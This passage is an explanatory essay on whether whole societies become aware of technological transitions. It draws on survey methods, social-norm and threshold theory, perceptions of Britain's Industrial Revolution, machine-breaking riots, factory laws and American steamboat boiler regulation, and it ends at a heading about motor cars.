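# Can a whole society become aware of a technological transition? The record from the Industrial Revolution to artificial intelligence

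## What it means for awareness to be shared

A technological transition is a change that a technology, or a group of technologies, brings to many parts of a society at once, such as work, homes, law, war and family life. The Industrial Revolution was one, the spread of the motor car was another, and artificial intelligence is now bringing a third. People who live through a transition see the part nearest to them, but they may not know that the whole is under way. Those who do know may not live among others who also know it and act on it. Historians, sociologists, pollsters and game theorists have all studied parts of the question of whether an entire society can share this knowledge and act on it, or whether the knowledge stays with engineers, officials and writers.

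A transition is easy to confuse with a hazard, meaning the danger of one product or process. Steam power brought both. A boiler that may burst is a hazard. It stands in one place, it injures particular people, and an inspector can condemn it. The replacement of hand work by steam-driven machinery was a transition. It had no single location, it enriched some people and ruined others, and a weaver who lost his trade could blame the mill owner or the price of bread without concluding that his whole society was changing. A public can be alert to bursting boilers and miss the transition, and a law that makes boilers safe does nothing for the weaver. Polls often fail to separate the two. Someone who tells a pollster that nuclear power worries her may be thinking of a leak at the local plant or of the kind of state that a nuclear industry requires, and her answer would be the same.

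### Five tests

"Aware" can describe several states of mind that need not occur together. Kause and colleagues (2026) mapped the research on how people think about nuclear weapons, treating beliefs, feelings, actions and knowledge as separate subjects. They found that the field is only starting to move beyond scattered, one-off studies. A similar division, with additions for how people rank an issue and what they expect of one another, gives five tests that apply to any technology.

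| Test | A survey question that measures it | The state it detects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have people heard of it? | "How much have you heard about X?", then "What is it?" | Awareness |
| Do they believe it? | "Do you expect X to happen within ten years?" | Belief |
| Does it worry them? | "How concerned are you about X?" | Concern |
| Do they rank it high? | "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" | Salience |
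| Do they expect others to take it seriously and act accordingly? | "Out of 100 people, how many do Y because of X? How many think you should?" | A social norm |

The follow-up about what the thing is matters because respondents can easily claim to have heard of something when they haven't. Believing that something will happen also doesn't imply a particular feeling about it. Mueller reports in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* that, since 1944, polling organizations have asked Americans some 200 times whether they expect their country to fight in another world war within some number of years. A person who answers yes may be terrified, resigned or indifferent.

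Pollsters usually measure fear by naming a danger and asking people to rate their concern on a scale. In November 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 69% of 2,538 American adults said they were extremely or somewhat concerned about a nuclear war in the next five years, the highest figure since that survey began in 2018. Because the question named the danger, the result doesn't show that two in three Americans were thinking about nuclear war before they were asked.

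The standard measure of what is on people's minds is the "most important problem" survey question, which doesn't name the danger and lets respondents answer in their own words. George Gallup developed it in the 1930s, and more than 450 American surveys have included it since 1950, according to *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011). A recent version comes from the Weidenbaum Center's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, which covers 10,492 people since 2023. The economy and inflation ranked highest across party lines, as they very often do.

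Prompted questions produce far higher figures than open ones, and dishonesty explains little of the difference. The teaching site IntroPsych cites a study by the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" appeared on a list of options, 61.5% of respondents chose it, but only 4.6% mentioned it when they had to supply their own answers. A list suggests answers that people were not thinking of, which is why Ferrario and Stantcheva, in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, recommend open questions for finding out what people consider first. Respondents can also say they are "somewhat concerned" about nuclear war, crime, rents and the schools all at once, whereas a question about the single most important problem makes them choose between a distant danger and this month's bills.

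The open question has its own slant, though, because it confines people to this country and to today. Yeager and his co-authors noticed this, so in September 2009 they randomly assigned about 900 American adults to four open versions, none of which mentioned a particular problem.

| What the open question asked for | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
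| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world, supposing that nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey two months later gave much the same result, with mentions of the environment rising from 2% with the traditional wording to 21% with the longest one. So a score of 1% on the traditional question is poor evidence that people do not care about a slow or worldwide danger, but better evidence that they do not regard it as their country's business now. Legislators who follow the traditional question will draw that second conclusion. Both points apply to every poll from the nuclear age onward, including current ones on AI. No such polls exist for the transitions before the 1930s, so historians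 have to infer the answers from petitions, newspapers, riots and laws.

### Why a belief is not yet a norm

Suppose that a whole population has heard of a transition, believes in it, worries about it and ranks it first. Each person might still do nothing, on the assumption that nobody else will. What is missing is a social norm, and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, gives an exact definition of one. Take a rule of behavior R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who meet two conditions:

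- They know that R exists and that it applies in situations of type S.
- They prefer to follow R in those situations provided that they hold two expectations. The *empirical expectation* is that enough other people do follow R. The *normative expectation* is that enough other people expect them to follow it, and for some individuals this has to include the possibility of reward or punishment.

The most important part of the definition is that the preference is conditional. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not other people do, so tooth-brushing is a habit. But she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. A norm can therefore exist even when nobody follows it, because many people can have the conditional preference without believing that its conditions are met.

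She also limits norms to situations where self-interest conflicts with the common good. She classes rules like driving on the right as conventions, because no one gains by driving on the left alone.

In this definition, R has to be something people do. "Machines are transforming society" cannot be a norm, however many people believe it, because no one can comply with it. A rule people can follow, such as "Ask anyone who stands for office what they would do about the machines", can be a norm. The situation is an election meeting, the population is the town's voters, and each voter has a self-interested reason not to comply, because it is easier to stay home and let somebody else ask. Planning a child's schooling around the transition could also become a norm if parents came to think badly of those who did not. To find a norm about a technology, a researcher therefore has to name the conduct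 first, and then ask people both whether others do it and whether others think they should.

### Common knowledge and its absence

What people expect of others depends on what those others know, and on what they know about each other. A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group when every member knows it. It is *common knowledge* when, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. When one student says it aloud, the others learn nothing new about the instructor, but every student now knows that the rest of the class knows.

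The difference can change behavior, as a puzzle in the same entry shows. Two women at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each knows that someone is messy. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on her face, and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped it off. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other woman would have seen no sauce, realized that the announcement was about her, and wiped her face at the first ring. Since the other woman didn't, both faces must be messy, and at the second ring both women wipe them. Neither could have worked this out without the announcement, even though it told them only what each had already seen.

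The game theorist Michael Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, applies the idea to *coordination problems*, where each person wants to take part only if others do. The standard case is a protest that is safe for a crowd but dangerous for a handful of people. In his everyday example, two co-workers are at opposite ends of a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only with the other. One sees the other look up at the shout but stays on the bus, because he cannot tell whether his colleague knows that he heard it too. Chwe concludes that ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts carry a message to each person and also let audience members see that the others have received it.

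Some experimental evidence supports this. On the website of CASBS, a research center at Stanford, Chwe describes a study in which a researcher named Arias played villagers a radio soap opera about violence against women. Attitudes did not change significantly among people who listened on a CD player at home, but they did change among those who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. Chwe's account predicts this contrast, though the meetings may also have changed attitudes because neighbors could talk and persuade one another.

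One objection to the idea of common knowledge is that nobody thinks through an endless series of "she knows that I know". Chwe addresses this objection in his book, and other theorists had already developed less demanding versions of the idea, such as common belief. These weaker versions are surely the relevant ones for a society of millions. People probably just notice that something appeared on a front page or in a broadcast that they assume everyone else saw.

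Without that openness, members of a group can systematically misjudge what their peers think and feel. The social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the concept of *pluralistic ignorance* to describe this a century ago, according to the review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). It matters most for technology when most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. She also considers a community where many women dislike wearing the veil, but each wears it because she takes the others' compliance as a sign of deep conviction. Her own compliance then misleads the others in the same way.

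News coverage can reinforce the error. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) argue that when media often report discrimination but seldom report the widespread support for diversity, their audiences will think that most Americans do not care much about diversity. The Oregon interviews also show how to detect pluralistic ignorance by asking people for their own view and their estimate of everyone else's, then comparing the two. Researchers have since done this for climate change.

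### Thresholds

Bicchieri does not say how many people count as "enough", and she expects the number to differ from person to person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already worked out the consequences of such differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's *threshold* is the number or proportion of others she would have to see act before she would act herself. Granovetter illustrates the model with a riot, but he also meant it to apply to strikes, voting, the adoption of new inventions and leaving a dull lecture.

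Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 joins, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one person, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

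The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the proportion who have joined by time t, and F(x) the proportion whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops where F(r) = r. In the original crowd, counting heads, one person has a threshold of 0, two have thresholds of 1 or less, three of 2 or less, so the total keeps climbing. In the altered crowd one person has a threshold of 0 and still only one has a threshold of 1 or less, so it sticks at one.

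Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. In the history of technology, a quiet public may likewise contain many people who would act if a few more did, and a mobilized one contains people who, like the man at 99, joined only because everybody else already had.

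Granovetter's model has two limitations. He did not test it on real groups, as Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, and it assumes that people act at exactly their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko let simulated people err about 3% of the time on average, so that someone waiting for two rioters would occasionally start after one. In groups of 1,000, with thresholds spread in a bell curve around a quarter of the group, everyone was participating within ten rounds. When people kept strictly to their thresholds, participation averaged 26%. Small errors could even set off a cascade in a group that had too few instigators to start one otherwise. The absence of one person therefore probably matters less in a large society than the example of the square suggests. Macy and Evtushenko still accept Granovetter's central point that a group can get stuck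 at a level of action that does not reflect what its members want.

### The experiment on committed minorities

If action depends on how many others act, a determined minority might tip a whole group. Earlier estimates of the minority needed ranged from 10% of the population, in simulations, to 40%, in studies of women in leadership. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for it, and the researchers paid them if the names matched and penalized them if not. Players saw only their own pair's choices, did not know how large the group was, and had no incentive to get the whole group to agree. Every group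 still settled quickly on one name.

Then the experimenters sent in confederates who pushed a different name. In the five groups where confederates were less than 25% of the total, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the other players adopted it. Uptake was between 72% and 100% where confederates were 25% to 27% of the group. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

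That is good evidence that tipping points exist, but the experimenters did not expect 25% to be a universal value. In their model, the critical size depends on how many past encounters people remember. They also noted that people emotionally attached to an old way of behaving could resist change more than the players, who had only just invented theirs. According to Centola and colleagues' supplementary materials, everyone in a group could meet everyone else, which is not true of any country. Centola was bolder in Research Live's *Tip the balance*, where he suggested that a few more people joining the cause could be enough to drive sexism out of an office culture.

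The gap is even wider for beliefs about technology. Centola's players only had to match names for a face, without believing anything about it or giving up something for the group. Unlike asking an awkward question at an election meeting, matching names is a convention in Bicchieri's sense, where each side gains by agreeing. A quarter of adults telling a pollster that a technology worries them is also not equivalent to Centola's quarter, who kept proposing the same name to a new partner each round.

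## The Industrial Revolution, 1760–1884

Between about 1760 and the middle of the nineteenth century, British manufacturers moved a growing share of their work from cottages and workshops into factories and increasingly ran their machines on steam. Cotton spinning changed first and fastest. Historians call this change the Industrial Revolution. It is the first transition for which one can ask whether people knew at the time what they were living through. The evidence is what economists, travelers, poets, politicians and rioters wrote or did, and it shows a good deal about the writers but much less about everyone else.

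The economic historian Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, describes the Industrial Revolution as "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". He says an ordinary man in the 1790s would have known all about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through another. This is a plausible guess, but Wrigley has better evidence about Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the founders of classical economics, because they wrote down their reasoning.

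### Why the economists ruled it out

The three economists had an argument that lasting growth was impossible. In Wrigley's account it runs as follows:

1. All production needs land, labor and capital. Labor and capital can increase, but the supply of land is fixed.
2. Nearly everything people make comes from the land. Fields supply food, pasture supplies wool and leather, and forests supply timber and the charcoal for smelting iron. Wrigley calls this an *organic* economy. More of one product leaves less room for the others.
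3. To raise total output, people must therefore farm poorer land or work the existing land harder.
4. Either way, each extra worker and each extra pound of capital adds less than the one before. These are *diminishing returns*.
5. Profits shrink until nobody has a reason to expand, and growth stops. Economists call this end point the *stationary state*.

To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a laborer's family needs 60 bushels of grain a year and his work on the best land yields 100. The farmer who employs him has 40 left over. As the population grows, farmers start farming land where the same work yields 80, which leaves 20, and then land where it yields 60, which leaves nothing. Farmers also bid against one another for the better fields, so the extra yield there goes to landlords as rent, and profits everywhere fall to the level on the worst land in use. Once that land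 yields only 60 bushels, no farmer gains by hiring another laborer.

The classical economists thought better techniques could delay the halt to growth but not prevent it. Ricardo blamed "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land". Smith expected low wages and low profits in any country that had acquired all the riches its soil and situation allowed. According to Wrigley's later chapter *The classical economists* (2016), both men knew how far England had advanced in the previous two centuries, but they saw no reason why most people should be better off at the end of an expansion than at its start.

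The argument had been right about every earlier economy. It failed in Britain because heat, and then motion, stopped depending on what the land could grow. Wrigley's figures in a VoxEU article imply that coal already supplied about 61% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1750s, two decades before Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*. By the first decade of the nineteenth century, shortly before Ricardo's *Principles*, the share was 79%. Smelting iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering all of Britain with trees. The economists almost certainly noticed coal, which Londoners had been burning at home since Tudor times. But they had no reason to think that it broke the rule, and it only partly did until steam engines could turn its heat into motion on a large scale.

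Some historians dispute this account. In *The Machinery Question and the Making of Political Economy 1815–1848*, Maxine Berg studied the long public argument over whether machines were necessary or good. She argues that technical change was among the main theoretical concerns of Ricardo and his successors, and that it made them optimists. A review of her book in the London Review of Books suggested that Ricardo's famous gloom about growth may be a misreading. Both sides may be partly right, since an economist can write at length about how machines affect wages and profits without imagining that output will keep doubling for two centuries.

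### What residents and visitors saw

In *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, Riello and O'Brien (2004) extend the charge of unawareness from three economists to most of the country. They conclude that awareness of any fundamental and irreversible change remained "confined and fragmented" before the middle of the nineteenth century. They list most of the population, most of the aristocracy and governing elite, and writers from Jane Austen to Byron among those who seemed unaware of it.

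The reasons they give mostly concern where people lived and which figures they had. Industry had left large parts of southern England, East Anglia, Wales, Scotland and Ireland unscarred. The ruling families spent most of the year in the countryside and the rest in London and Bath. Politicians watched export and import figures more closely than factories. Until the first census, in 1801, a significant minority of educated people thought the population was stagnant or falling. Educated residents reacted to machinery, factories and growing towns, but they saw each separately. That became harder as the towns grew. England had 15 towns of more than 20,000 people in 1801 and 63 in 1851.

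Foreign visitors, to whom the whole country was strange, certainly noticed the machines. Riello and O'Brien examined about 90 diaries and travel books by visitors from Europe and America, mostly written between 1815 and 1851, and used about 70 of them. Flora Tristan, a French socialist, saw a 500-horsepower steam engine and wrote that it filled the soul with terror. Another traveler, Escher, compared the factory chimneys to Egyptian obelisks. But the French economist Michel Chevalier complained that such visitors admired the ships, the gaslight and the height of the chimneys without ever asking where the wealth came from.

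Most of them also thought that what they saw was peculiar to England and that their own countries could therefore avoid it. They found the towns deplorable and hoped to have the machines without the slums. Americans contrasted the factory workers of Manchester with the well-dressed mill girls of New England. The businessman Francis Cabot Lowell spent two years touring the Lancashire cotton mills and went home to Massachusetts intending to mechanize without creating a similar class of workers. These people knew about the technology and worried about it, but many did not believe that their own countries would go through the whole change.

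Riello and O'Brien admit that their sample isn't representative. The travelers could afford to travel, and they wrote down what was unusual and left out what looked like home. The travel books also aren't evidence of what British people knew, so the two historians rely on earlier scholars' reading of British sources for that. Other historians have read those sources differently.

### A name from abroad

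The history of the term "Industrial Revolution" seems at first to favor the skeptics. Riello and O'Brien trace it to observers on the Continent, beginning with Otto in 1799. In *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, Coleman (1989) writes that French writers in the 1820s used *révolution industrielle* mostly as a figure of speech, comparing changes such as the use of spinning machines in a town like Rouen to their political revolution. The economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui went further in 1837, writing that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England. Two years later the Belgian Natalis Briavoinne devoted a chapter to the subject.

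Friedrich Engels made it a theory. He came to Manchester in 1842, aged 22, to work in a branch of his father's firm. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, published in German in 1845, he called it "well-known" that the textile inventions and the steam engine had set off an industrial revolution, and he ranked it with the political revolution in France. It can't have been well known in England under that name, since Coleman finds the term in none of the major English sources that Engels used. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that opening a country to foreign trade sometimes causes "a complete industrial revolution", but only in passing, and in later editions he softened it to "a sort of industrial revolution".

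England had the factories but lacked the term "industrial revolution" because, Coleman argues, neither word fitted. To the English, "revolution" meant the overthrow of a government, and "industry" still usually meant hard work. They spoke instead of "manufactures" and "the manufacturing system". This vocabulary changed from the 1860s, when they began to worry about foreign competition. Between October 1881 and the summer of 1882, the Oxford reformer Arnold Toynbee lectured on the Industrial Revolution in England. He died in 1883, and his lectures were published in 1884 as the first book with the term in its title. He may have taken the idea from Marx or Engels, though Coleman can't prove it.

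### Those who saw it anyway

The absence of a word is weak evidence that people lacked the idea. Corfield (2014), in *Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions*, points out that infectious diseases existed long before anyone named them, and she collects British descriptions of great change from throughout the eighteenth century. The most impressive is by the poet Robert Southey, who published it in 1807 while posing as a Spanish visitor. He wrote that in less than fifty years London had doubled in extent, canals had crossed the island, and the manufacturing system had reached its utmost point. He thought the steam engine almost as important as the invention of printing, and he saw change even in "the dress and manners of every rank of society". Southey was describing a technological transition in the full sense, 77 years before Toynbee's book appeared.

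Some of Corfield's evidence is weaker. In 1754, before most of the famous inventions, a writer in the *Gentleman's Magazine* claimed that England was no more like the England of thirty years before than it was like Borneo or Madagascar. People in many periods have felt that the world had changed beyond recognition since their youth, so such a remark counts for little unless the writer, like Southey, says what had changed and connects the change to machines.

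Some people in Britain recognized the transition while it was happening. Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, quotes the journalist William Combe, who wrote in 1789 that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". One water wheel could by then spin more than 4,000 threads at once. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that a man who had been away since 1792 would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered". Two years later he supported a campaign to put a statue of the steam engineer James Watt in Westminster Abbey, an honor no inventor had received. Hardy argues that by the 1830s the belief that cotton and steam had transformed Britain had become an orthodoxy. This evidence suggests that the governing elite noticed the change before mid-century. Critics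 noticed it too. Peter Gaskell wrote in 1833 of a revolution in the moral and social condition of half the nation, and Thomas Carlyle coined the word "industrialism" to denounce it.

In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, Berg and Hudson (1990) cite opinion from the period to dispute economic historians who had concluded from national growth rates that there was no revolution. They say many people at the time had "little doubt" about the size of the change. They cite Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote that the progress of manufactures exceeded all credibility, and the mill owner Robert Owen, who added that the working classes could no longer obtain the comforts their labor had once bought. Riello and O'Brien name the same two men, but as exceptions. The two pairs of historians disagree about how many others saw the change, and neither has a count. Colquhoun had studied the cotton trade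 since the 1780s and Owen ran a mill, so they are better evidence for what specialists knew than for what most people knew.

Berg's account of the machinery question helps to explain how people could watch so much change and still not call it a transition. Berg writes that opinion about machines was divided at every level of society. It was far from clear whether the first mechanized factories heralded an inevitable economic revolution or were one course among several, which the country might modify or even reject. Someone in 1820 who saw the power loom as an experiment that Parliament could still stop was not blind. He was wrong about the outcome, or perhaps only about who would decide it. (The same argument returned in the twentieth century over automation.)

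### Broken machines

Many people who never wrote about the future of manufacturing acted against machines. From 1811, textile workers who called themselves Luddites smashed machinery in the Midlands and the North of England. Whatever they thought about society at large, they attacked the machines of their own trades. Historians long treated them as a mob. Hobsbawm, in *The machine breakers*, quotes a respected work of 1950 that still called Luddism "pointless" and "frenzied". He traces such judgments to opinions about machinery that middle-class writers formed in the early nineteenth century and passed on.

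The best-measured case comes from farming. Laborers spent the winter threshing, which meant separating grain from husks by hand with a flail. This work brought in as much as half of their income for the season. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began the Swing riots, named after a mythical Captain Swing. The riots grew to more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. After the army restored order, a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

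In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added machines listed in official farming surveys, and matched the results to the riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes where they found no machine and 26.1% where they found one.

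That comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected the number of machines but was otherwise unconnected with unrest, and chose soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines. They also had fewer riots in 1830–32, although clay had made no difference to unrest in earlier decades. By this method, each extra machine led to more than six extra riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 by simple regression.

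The estimates differ so widely that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Much of the difference probably comes from poor records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but the machines had been advertised in only 36 of those. The published figures also imply that about nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no machine on record, so missing records or other grievances must account for most of the unrest. Other grievances included a bad harvest and a strained system of poor relief. Riots were also more common near the village where the first one broke out, which is consistent with Granovetter's model, in which people wait to see others act first.

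The geography of the riots suggests that men rioted where a machine had taken their winter wages and they had nothing else to live on. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in remote ones. Caprettini and Voth think this was because laborers near the towns could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which the poor used to keep a cow or a few sheep. If hostility to industrial society as a whole had driven the riots, one would expect more trouble close to the factories.

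The riots may have slowed the spread of machines. The abstract of a 2017 version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting fell for decades in the affected areas. The published article does not repeat this finding, which is a reason to be cautious about it.

### Children and the ten-hour day

A different public became concerned about factory children. In 1796 Thomas Percival, a Manchester doctor, pressed for local reforms in the mills. Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802, and Hardy lists others in 1819, 1833, 1844, 1847, 1850 and 1853. The early acts dealt with apprentices and children in cotton mills. The act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and sent inspectors to check, and the act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. By then the campaign for the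 ten-hour day had been a mass movement for more than a decade.

That campaign came nearest in this period to a social norm about technology. It had a rule that people could keep or break, that nobody should work in a mill for more than ten hours a day. A mill owner who kept it alone would have lost business to rivals who ran longer, so even a sympathetic owner had reason to wait for the others. This is the conditional preference in Bicchieri's definition, and the law gave owners assurance that the others would comply. How many owners had this preference is unknown. The rule also concerned only working hours, so a country could enforce it without forming any view of how steam power would change society.

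### Which came first, the harm or the transition?

These events only partly support the common view that people reacted to particular harms long before they recognized the transition.

| Period | Reactions to a particular harm | Descriptions of a wider change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1780–1799 | Percival's reforms in Manchester (1796) | Combe (1789), Otto (1799) |
| 1800–1815 | Factory Act (1802), Luddites (from 1811) | Southey (1807), Colquhoun (1814), Owen (1815) |
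| 1816–1835 | Factory Acts (1819, 1833), Swing riots (1830), ten-hours movement | Liverpool (1822), Gaskell (1833) |
| 1836–1853 | Factory Acts (1844, 1847, 1850, 1853) | Blanqui (1837), Engels (1845) |

Among people who published, there was no long delay. Combe wrote before the first Factory Act and Southey before the Luddites. Often the same person wrote about both the wider change and its particular harms. Owen's 1815 pamphlet, which Corfield cites, discussed the factories' effects on the country and ways to correct what most damaged health and morals in them. Owen approached the larger subject through the harm to mill workers, and Hardy thinks this was true of Britain generally, where people came to argue about modern life by arguing about cotton mills.

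The evidence supports the claim much better for the population at large. The left-hand column lists crowds, while the right-hand column lists authors and one prime minister. Thousands of people broke machines or campaigned for shorter hours, but there is no sign that comparable numbers thought Britain was passing from one kind of society to another. This doesn't prove that few people thought so, because farm laborers left few statements of what they believed. A weaver may also have understood what was happening to the country but thought he could only do something about the loom in front of him.

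The idea of the transition eventually reached ordinary people, largely as history. Coleman traces it from Toynbee's book into textbooks, socialist pamphlets and evening classes. The Workers' Educational Association taught adults in their free time, and by 1914 more than half its tutorial classes were studying economics and economic history, including machines that had been in use since before the students' grandparents were born.

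## Steam boilers and motor cars, 1830–1990

The students in those evening classes learned about steam long after it had come into use. Americans along the Ohio and the Mississippi learned about one of its dangers much sooner, because steamboat boilers kept exploding within sight of their towns. The response came mostly from officials and engineers, but the motor car, which killed far more people, changed the habits of almost everyone who used a street.

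### Boilers at the dock

Most of the explosions happened at or near docks, and *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why. At a landing the crew kept the fire burning to save time, but the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. According to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), the water usually covered the flues, the tubes that carried hot gas through the boiler, by only an inch. When the water sank below the flues, the bare metal overheated and weakened until the boiler burst.

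On April 25, 1838, the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, just after it had taken on a group of immigrants. The blast threw wreckage and human remains onto both banks of the Ohio. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that more than 300 people were on board and 117 survived, while Langlois and his co-authors report 151 dead. Estimates of deaths from all American steamboat explosions up to 1848 range from 2,221 to 3,270.

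Newspapers demanded action, but Bernhardt found no sign of unusual concern among the passengers. They were in more danger than anyone except the crew, and they almost certainly knew that boilers exploded. Some got bored on long trips and pressed their captains to race other boats.

Few people knew why boilers exploded. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis in 1830, killing perhaps 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out. This was the first federal money for private research. The experimenters built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one to test the popular theories. They found that water in a boiler did not break down into hydrogen, which some people thought caused the explosions. Pumping cold water into an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further, although another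 theory held that the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. The experimenters also took a boiler to a quarry and blew it up by raising the pressure slowly, which showed that rivermen were wrong to believe that only a sudden rise was dangerous.

These findings spread slowly. Five hundred copies of the Institute's report were printed, in addition to the version in its journal. In December 1850, the boilers of the *Knoxville* exploded. Earlier that day, at New Orleans, a boy on board had offered the engineer a pamphlet about explosions, and the engineer had replied that he understood his business.

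The House of Representatives resisted regulation until the *Moselle* disaster. Congress then passed the first federal safety law in July 1838, but it was weak. Local judges appointed the inspectors, whose only income was the five dollars a boat's owner paid for each inspection, and the law did not say what they should look for. A second law, in 1852, created a proper inspection service. According to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, nine supervising inspectors oversaw local inspectors, who certified boats and licensed engineers and pilots. Every year, the local inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and test it at one and a half times its working pressure.

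In "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the historian John G. Burke argued that public outcry and expert knowledge overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues accept that the second law worked but dispute that the unregulated system was failing. They calculated explosions on the western rivers per mile traveled by passengers and crew. This rate fell by about two-thirds between 1835–37 and 1850–52, and they found no effect of the 1838 law. They credit better pumps, iron and gauges, and perhaps owners who supervised their crews more closely. They then projected the earlier trend past 1852 and compared it with the actual rate.

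| Year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Projection without the 1852 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 1856 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

The drop is large, and its timing fits the law. But the same method also found a weaker drop when the law was falsely dated to 1854 or 1856, so something else may have been improving too. The gap had also narrowed by 1860, which suggests that the law brought forward some safety improvements that would have come anyway.

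Steamboat owners themselves pressed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and his co-authors suggest this may have been because no owner wanted to pay for a qualified man while rivals hired cheap ones. The mill owners of the ten-hours campaign had faced the same problem. But the law had much less effect where engineers thought a rule was foolish. The Treasury had hundreds of boats fit the Evans safety guard, an alarm triggered by an alloy that melted when the boiler grew too hot. Engineers called it "humbug" and disabled it. The government prosecuted one of them in 1859, but the device had disappeared by the early 1860s.

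### One disaster or many deaths

Political scientists would call the loss of the *Moselle* a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible disaster that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. Such an event can push a legislature to act before anyone knows what would work. When the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor in 1824, Congress considered a bill on high-pressure boilers but had too little time and information to pass it. The *Helen McGregor* led to the experiments, and the *Moselle* led to a law with no measurable effect. By 1852 legislators could draw on the experiments and 14 years of experience with that law, and there had been a new run of explosions. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven of these in eight months, with more than 700 deaths. That toll looks too high, since the figures from Langlois and his co-authors imply only about 240 deaths on the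 western rivers in all of 1852.

The historian Louis Hunter thought that the shock of single disasters, often "at one's doorstep", moved the public more than total losses did. Motor cars were about as deadly as steamboat explosions for the distance traveled. In 1852 explosions on the western rivers killed 0.12 people per million person-miles, and in 1923–27 cars killed 0.18 per million vehicle-miles. (A vehicle-mile can equal several person-miles, because a car may hold several people.) But cars killed people one or two at a time, in every city every week.

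People probably learn different things from a distant catastrophe than from a death nearby. Most people who read about a distant catastrophe will never be in that situation, so they can only ask officials to act. A parent who hears that a car has killed a child on the next street can change what her own children do the next day. Her neighbors will see the change, and the next accident or near miss will remind them all of the danger. But people can draw opposite lessons from a death in the street, either that drivers should slow down or that walkers should keep out of the way.

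### Who belongs in the street?

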